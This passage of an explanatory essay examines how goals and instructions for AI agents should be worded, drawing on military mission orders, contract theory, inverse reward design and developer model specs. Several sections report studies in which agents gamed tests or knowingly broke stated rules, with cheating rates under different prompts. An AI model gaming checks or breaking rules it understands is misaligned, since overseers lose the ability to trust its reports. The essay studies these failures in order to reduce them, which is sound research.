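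**The agent understood the instruction and ignored it.** This seems to be the main cause in Vaid's experiments, where the rule was explicit and the same model usually obeyed it when working alone. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, found similar behaviour outside programming. They had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant, with instructions that included a regulation about buying from environmentally certified suppliers. The models broke the rule more than 6,000 times across the experiments. In 96% of those cases they mentioned the rule in their stated reasoning, so they did not need a clearer definition of it.

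**The agent lost track during a long task.** An agent building a large program may forget how an early part works, or never plan how the parts will fit together. Some *SpecBench* failures look like this, though we can't distinguish them from deliberate cheating by the gap alone. Stating the goal differently at the start would probably do little, but a functional goal could still help if the agent had to test the function repeatedly as it worked. For the clinic, a failed trial booking on the second day would remind the agent of a requirement it had stopped considering. The test has to cover the whole function, since repeated feature tests in *SpecBench* did not prevent the gap.

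### What happens when the wording changes

Zhong and colleagues tried four versions of the instructions on small problems whose tests contradicted each other. The loosest told the agent to follow the specification and pass all the tests, which was impossible. The second dropped the requirement to pass the tests. The strictest told the agent to look for flawed tests, and to stop and explain if it found any. The researchers also tried a similar strict prompt on the larger SWE-bench tasks, and then gave agents a way to end the run by flagging the task for a human.

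The table compares these changes with Vaid's sentence about acceptance.

| Change to the instructions | Model and task | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the demand to pass all tests | GPT-5 and o3, small problems | Over 85% | Over 85% |
| Tell the agent to stop and explain flawed tests | GPT-5, small problems | Over 85% | 1% |
| Tell the agent to stop and explain flawed tests | o3, small problems | Over 85% | 33% |
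| Use a similar strict prompt | GPT-5, larger tasks | 66% | 54% |
| Use a similar strict prompt | Claude Opus 4.1, larger tasks | 55% | 50% |
| Let the agent end the run by flagging the task | GPT-5, larger tasks | 54% | 9% |
| Let the agent end the run by flagging the task | o3, larger tasks | 49% | 12% |
| Add that code passing the visible tests is accepted | GPT-5.6 Luna, small problems | 6% | 44% |

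Dropping the demand to pass all tests is the change most like replacing an end-state goal with a functional one. The agent no longer had to reach a recorded condition, only to write a program that behaved as described. Cheating stayed above 85%, but the agents could still see the tests and received feedback when they failed, so the old goal remained in their environment after it was removed from the instructions.

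Telling agents what to do if they could not succeed honestly worked much better. On the larger tasks, the strict prompt had only a small effect while the software kept returning failed submissions for another try. Letting the models leave the task sharply reduced cheating by the OpenAI models but helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. The clinic's manager could add a similar instruction: "If you can't keep bookings working during the move, leave the old server running and tell me why."

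Vaid's result suggests the opposite. Agents cheated far more when they were given a sentence that only described how the check worked, although the rule against cheating had not changed. These agents worked alone, while the agents without the sentence worked in teams. But in a separate experiment, lone agents without the sentence rarely cheated, so the sentence is the likely cause. A manager who writes "I will count the records at noon" may therefore be giving the agent a second, easier goal.

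Clearer instructions don't always help. In the course project with o3, they made no difference, but adding an instruction about the situation reduced cheating from ten runs out of ten to three. The reduction is large, but the sample was small and covered only one task.

Okamoto and colleagues varied the wording of a rule more systematically. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. When the instructions said that the regulation "requires" certified suppliers and mentioned no penalty, ten of the twelve models complied every time. When the instructions instead said neutrally that the state had enacted a regulation, compliance ranged from 100% for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash to 19% for Z.ai's GLM 4.7 Flash. Some of that drop may come from uncertainty about whether the rule was binding.

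Adding accurate detail could also reduce compliance. In one version, the instructions kept the word "requires" but added that an audit was unlikely and the fine would be $2,400. The fine equaled what a company would save by using the cheapest uncertified supplier, so breaking the rule would save money on average unless an audit was certain. Compliance by Google's Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100% to 34%, while five of the other models still complied every time.

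This may matter for goals that state a degree, since some agents might treat the clinic's 5% error allowance as permission to make that many errors. Okamoto and colleagues tested penalties, not thresholds, so this is only a possibility.

No published experiment seems to have compared end-state and functional wording. Researchers could give the clinic's migration to two groups of agents, one with each wording, and give both groups the same tools, noon check and option to stop and report a problem. They would make trial bookings for the next three days without warning the agents. If the agents with the functional goal left more patients able to book, the end-state wording probably omitted something the agents needed to know. If both groups did equally badly, the researchers could read the transcripts to see whether the agents had forgotten about the bookings or had decided that passing the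 noon check was enough.

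## Does the definition do the work, or the shared understanding behind it?

Suppose a brigade must cross a bridge within range of an enemy gun battery, and its commander orders an artillery unit to neutralize the battery until the brigade has crossed. Under the US Army's definition, the guns must be unable to interfere, and the task ends with the crossing. The order includes no instruction to spare the hospital beside the guns or to save the shells the unit will need tomorrow. It also doesn't specify whether the brigade has crossed once its last tank is over the river or only once its last fuel lorry is. The artillery commander will probably still get all of this right because of training, the law of armed conflict and common sense.

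This is a serious objection to borrowing goals from doctrine. If military orders work because officers already understand each other, a developer who copies the wording for an AI agent may be copying the part that matters least.

### What commanders leave out

The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) tells commanders to issue "mission orders", which give subordinates a result to achieve and let them choose the method. A mission order includes the commander's intent, which briefly states the operation's purpose along with its end state, meaning the conditions the commander wants when the operation ends.

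The intent should fit into a short paragraph that soldiers two levels down can remember, because they may have to act on it after losing contact with headquarters. It is broader than the purpose of a single task. For example, the artillery's purpose is to protect the crossing, while the intent might be to cut off an enemy retreat before nightfall. An officer who knew the intent would realise that a safe crossing tomorrow morning would be too late.

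Mission orders are short partly because commanders should never repeat standing procedures or anything the force commonly understands. The U.S. Army also lets them use ordinary English verbs as well as the 27 defined ones, provided the unit shares an understanding of the task. Of the seven principles of mission command, only commander's intent and mission orders concern what the commander says or writes. The other five (competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance) depend on people training and working together. The manual warns that shared understanding takes time to establish and is "perishable".

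### When a task stops serving its purpose

Suppose the unit fixing the enemy's reserve sees it start to retreat away from FALON. The literal task is to keep the reserve where it is. But a commander who knows that the purpose is to keep the reserve out of the battle for FALON might let it leave, since that could achieve the purpose with less fighting.

The U.S. Army calls this kind of judgement disciplined initiative, and requires it of subordinates when their orders no longer fit the situation. They must consider whether departing from those orders would further the higher commander's intent, and whether the benefit outweighs the risk of disrupting coordination with the rest of the operation. If there is time, they report the new situation and recommend what to do. If they can't reach the commander, or an opportunity is about to pass, they must act without permission. Under the manual, subordinates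 who are unsure whether to report first or act should act, as long as they stay within the intent.

One of the manual's examples is the invasion of Sicily in July 1943. About 3,400 American paratroopers had orders to form a buffer zone ahead of the 7th Army's landing from the sea, but winds of up to 40 knots scattered them far from their drop zones. Small groups cut communication lines, set up roadblocks and attacked whatever enemy positions they found, rather than spending hours regrouping. A force with a fraction of its planned strength neutralized 16 pillboxes that controlled key roads. The worst German reports put the number of attackers at ten times the true figure. Although the paratroopers could no longer carry out the plan, they could still keep the enemy from concentrating against the landing.

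The Army picked a story that ended well, so we can't learn much from it about how often a subordinate's initiative has wrecked somebody else's plan. But it does show why a definition can't be enough, because a dozen lost soldiers couldn't have worked out what to do next from any wording of "form a buffer zone" alone.

Suppose the clinic's agent discovers on the second day that the new website is showing patients' records to strangers. Every booking request is succeeding, so the agent would meet its goal by leaving the site up. An agent that understood why the clinic takes bookings would take the site down and call the manager.

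### Contracts with gaps

Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't cover everything that might happen. Almost all contracts are incomplete, because nobody can foresee every case and writing them all down would cost too much. They still work because law and custom supply the missing terms. A customer who hires a removals firm to empty a house by noon doesn't have to forbid the movers from throwing plates out of the window. The movers already know not to, and a court would probably make them pay for the plates if they did.

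An AI agent's objective is incomplete in the same way, but an agent that only maximises its reward cannot fill the gaps. If the reward depends only on emptying the house by noon, breaking plates doesn't lower it. On this view, drafting better objectives helps only up to a point, and researchers also need to build agents that can supply implied terms as people do, by drawing on the norms and institutions around an agreement.

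### Treating a stated reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives a mathematical method for doing some of this. The agent treats the reward function it was given as evidence about what the designer wanted, taking into account the situations the designer had in mind.

Their example is an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't mention lava because she doesn't expect the robot to meet any. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is more likely to choose a reward if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment:

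P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × *V*)

Here *V* is how good the resulting behaviour is, on average, according to the true reward, and β reflects how skilled the designer is. The agent then works backwards with Bayes' rule:

P(true reward | stated reward) ∝ P(stated reward | true reward) × P(true reward)

Suppose the robot considers two possible true rewards that differ only in whether lava is harmless or disastrous. The training map has no lava, so *V* is the same for both, and Alice would be equally likely to write the reward she wrote in either case. The robot therefore learns nothing about lava from her silence, and if it began with even odds that lava was disastrous, those odds don't change.

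The robot also has to act sensibly on that doubt. If it thinks a square of lava is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10, the average is 0, and a robot that maximises the average will take a short cut through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot plan for the worst of the rewards it considered plausible. In simulated maps where 5% of the squares were lava, this robot avoided lava much better than one that took Alice's reward literally. The task was considerably harder for both robots when they had to rely on a terrain-classifying program that could mistake lava for the target.

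Another test used two sensors that always agreed in training. In the new map, one sensor classified some squares as the target while the other classified them as grass. The cautious robot went to a target that both sensors classified as the target. The clinic's record count and trial bookings are a similar pair, since they would normally agree and would disagree only when something has gone wrong.

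An agent that reasoned this way about "the new database contains all records" would ask what the manager had in mind. If every migration the manager had seen produced readable records, mentioning the format in the goal would not have changed the results, so the agent couldn't take the omission as a sign that the format doesn't matter.

The method has a drawback, because a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid good surprises, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be the key to using the method well. Their model also assumes that designers make random errors, while real designers may make the same mistake repeatedly. The robot can only infer a reward that is among the possibilities it considers.

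### An agent that checks what you meant

The essay *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* puts those questions at the centre of the agent's design. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. The essay proposes that an AGI's main goal should be to "do what I mean and check".

The agent is meant to act like a good employee, working out what people mean by their instructions without acting on its own theory of what they want deep down. When a good employee is asked for a report for the first time, they repeat back what it will contain and when it will be ready. If they are told to increase sales of one product, they won't do so by taking customers from another. Even if they feel sure that the boss needs a holiday, they ask before arranging one.

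A system that follows instructions is attractive because developers wouldn't have to settle what is good for humanity before building it. It would follow an instruction to stop like any other, and people could question and correct it as it became more capable. Even if it followed instructions only roughly, they could use its help to improve it.

The essay acknowledges many dangers. A system that took the goal to an extreme might kill its user after the first instruction so that nobody could interrupt. Its goal of following future instructions could conflict with shutting down when told to. Power would stay with whoever gave the instructions, and the approach depends on AI improving slowly enough for people to notice problems. The essay offers arguments but no experiments, and it suggests that pausing development might be wiser still.

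It also estimates that language models understand what people mean more than 90% of the time. That estimate may be too low for current models, but even a high rate leaves room for mistakes in a long job, so checking an interpretation matters as much as inferring it. At exactly 90%, an agent given 20 separate instructions would have only a 12% chance of understanding them all, if the errors were independent.

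### How developers tell models to read instructions

AI companies have had to write rules on this for models already in use. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. The October 2025 edition gives instructions different levels of authority because OpenAI's overarching goals are too broad to dictate what a model should do in complex cases where they might conflict (OpenAI, 2025). Under these rules, a model should obey users and developers except in specific categories of request that call for a refusal or a safer answer. OpenAI asks models to consider the intent and context of an instruction as well as its literal wording.

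Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks them to interpret instructions "neither too literally nor too liberally" and to pay attention to underlying goals and unstated standards. An agent may use its freedom to interpret instructions to make its work easier, so the constitution also warns the models against motivated reasoning that would let them finish some version of a task, and allows them to report that they can't do the task as specified.

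OpenAI has some evidence on how far a general document can guide interpretation. It tests whether models follow its Model Spec by having another model grade their answers. In theory the grader should need only the Model Spec, but OpenAI found that it graded more accurately when also given a short note on what counts as compliance in each case. In one test, a user asks for three romantic poems to choose from, but according to the note only a single haiku complies, presumably because the developer had allowed no other output. Without the note, a grader might reasonably have preferred an answer with all three poems.

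### What definitions add

The grader did better with a definition even though it already had pages of general guidance. Definitions and shared understanding often support each other in this way. According to *Mission Command*, shared understanding begins with doctrine and professional education, which give soldiers a common language and let hastily assembled units work together. Two officers who have never met can therefore both know what *neutralize* means.

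Precise terms also make it easier to infer what an order leaves unsaid. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their method with the way people interpret ordinary speech. Someone who hears "some of the apples are red" usually concludes that not all of them are, because the speaker could easily have said "all". A list of defined verbs lets a subordinate reason the same way about the verbs a commander didn't choose. A commander who orders a unit to suppress a machine gun could have written *destroy*, so the choice suggests that a temporary effect is enough. The unit could infer much less from an order to "deal with" the gun.

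Shared understanding can also fail without anyone noticing. Before 2019, the US Army used "mission command" for a philosophy of command, a system and a group of related tasks. According to its manual, this created ambiguity and led commanders to expect different things of each other. The U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command* quotes General Stephen Townsend, then head of its Training and Doctrine Command, as saying that many in the Army found the idea "confusing or insincere". The Army responded partly by defining its terms more clearly. If people who share schools and a career path can misunderstand an idea central to their organisation, a clinic manager and an AI agent can misunderstand each other too.

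A definition gives people something specific to disagree about. If the agent repeats back "at least 95% of requests will succeed in every 24-hour period", the manager can object that Monday morning matters more than Sunday night. If it says only that it will keep patients happy, the manager will probably agree and learn nothing. Checking, in "do what I mean and check", therefore works better when the agent describes its plan specifically enough to be wrong.

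A sincere inference about intent can also be wrong. The commander who let the enemy's reserve retreat from FALON may not have known that a second force was on its way to destroy that reserve. With a defined task, headquarters can at least see that the unit departed from its order and ask why. If the order had been to "help with FALON", the commander could have defended almost any decision.

For AI agents, the greater worry may be that they understand the intent and act against it. METR concluded that models that gamed its tests knew their users would object, and the purchasing assistants described earlier usually mentioned the rule they were breaking. A fuller account of the purpose might only have given these agents better excuses. A definition wouldn't have made them obey either, but it would have let someone else catch them without guessing their motives.

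For the same reason, armies don't rely on shared understanding alone. Commanders who use mission orders still have to supervise their subordinates, and the subordinates answer for how they use the authority they're given. The orders General Mattis preferred to effects-based plans also included a clear task.

### Giving a machine the commander's intent

If purpose matters this much, developers might try to give it to machines directly. *A Computational Interface to Translate Strategic Intent* tested a small part of that idea with Risk, a board game about conquering territory. Players placed 14 troops on a map and rated how well each of six goals, such as fighting as many battles as possible, matched their strategy. They also chose up to eight constraints, such as placing troops on a particular continent, then described the strategy in their own words. The researchers collected 1,053 examples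 from 230 people and trained a small language model to predict the goals and constraints from the descriptions and troop positions.

They then compared the model with other people and with ChatGPT, using 30 strategies that the model had not seen.

| Who inferred the intent | Goals correct, out of 6 | Constraints correct, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 2.76 | 5.53 |
| People | 1.87 | 4.28 |
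| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 2.10 | 3.80 |

The model beat the average person but got more than half of the goals wrong. The researchers divided each goal's rating into five levels, so random guessing would get 1.2 out of 6 right on average. People who read another player's roughly 100-word description of a strategy did only slightly better than chance.

Some of this difficulty comes from the scale. As the researchers point out, players may have had different ideas of what a given rating meant. Everyone did better on the constraints, many of which were concrete enough to check on the board. That fits the case for precise terms, although the two scores aren't strictly comparable because the goals and constraints had different sets of possible answers. There is also some support for the value of context, since in a separate comparison the model's accuracy on constraints fell from 68% to 65% when it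 couldn't see where the player had put the troops.

The test was probably easier than real life in one respect, because the players wrote their descriptions after choosing from the lists and may have reused the same words. GPT-3.5 is very old, and current models might do much better. But nobody used the inferred goals to play the game, so the experiment can't show whether an agent with a partly correct idea of someone's intent would serve that person well.

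Annett and Giordano (2026), two researchers at the US National Defense University, make a more ambitious proposal in *Synthesized Command & Control*. They argue that asking a human to approve each strike puts human control too late in the process, because software may already have positioned the forces and ranked the targets, leaving the human with a narrow choice. Approving every earlier step would take too long. They want developers to build the commander's intent into the software beforehand, as constraints and as weights on different kinds of behaviour.

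An article in Breaking Defense describes an agent's behaviour as a spectrum, *A*(*f*), where *f* is how quickly each part of the behaviour changes. Intent, policy limits and long-term objectives belong at the slow end, and reactions to local events at the fast end. A weighting function, *W*(*f*), preserves the slow parts and strengthens or weakens the fast ones to suit the mission and the acceptable risk. Applying *W*(*f*) to *A*(*f*) gives the system's actual behaviour, *S*(*f*).

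This captures one feature of good orders, that the purpose should stay fixed while the methods change. But Annett and Giordano report no tests, and they don't explain how a sentence like "cut off the enemy's retreat before nightfall" would become a set of weights. Whoever chose the weights would be writing another specification, which could be incomplete or gamed like any other. It might also be harder for a commander to read than the sentence it replaced. The paratroopers in Sicily could apply their purpose to a situation nobody had planned for. It is unclear whether weights chosen in advance would allow that.

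### Telling the two views apart

Researchers could test how much the definition contributes by varying it separately from the purpose. They might give one group of agents the clinic's goal with its numbers, another only the reason for the move, a third both, and a fourth only a request to "keep bookings working". The groups would probably perform similarly in an ordinary migration, because capable agents can guess what a clinic needs.

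Harder cases would be more informative. For example, the website might start leaking patient records while bookings continued to succeed. If agents that knew only the numbers left it running, and agents that also knew the purpose shut it down, then knowing the purpose would help agents handle a case that the definition can't cover. But if all the groups shut the site down, the agents must already have had enough common sense, and the manager would gain little by explaining the purpose.

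Another case would tempt the agents to interpret the purpose in their own favour. Suppose bookings begin to fail at night and the repair is tedious. An agent told only to serve the patients might decide that nobody books at that hour and skip the repair. If agents given both the purpose and the definition's numbers fixed the fault more often than agents given only the purpose, the definition would be adding something that understanding the purpose did not.

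The researchers should also ask several people to judge from each run's records whether the agent succeeded. Precise wording might make these judges agree more often without changing how the agents behave. It would then be useful mainly for assessment, and a manager could write the definition as much for whoever checks the work as for the agent.

A similar test could compare officers from two allied armies, who may share much of their experience and the same law of war but define *seize* differently, as the developers of the planning program CADET expected. If both groups drew up the same plan from the same order, their common background would matter more than the definition. Giving that order to civilians who had learned the definitions but had no military training would then show how well someone can plan from the definitions alone.
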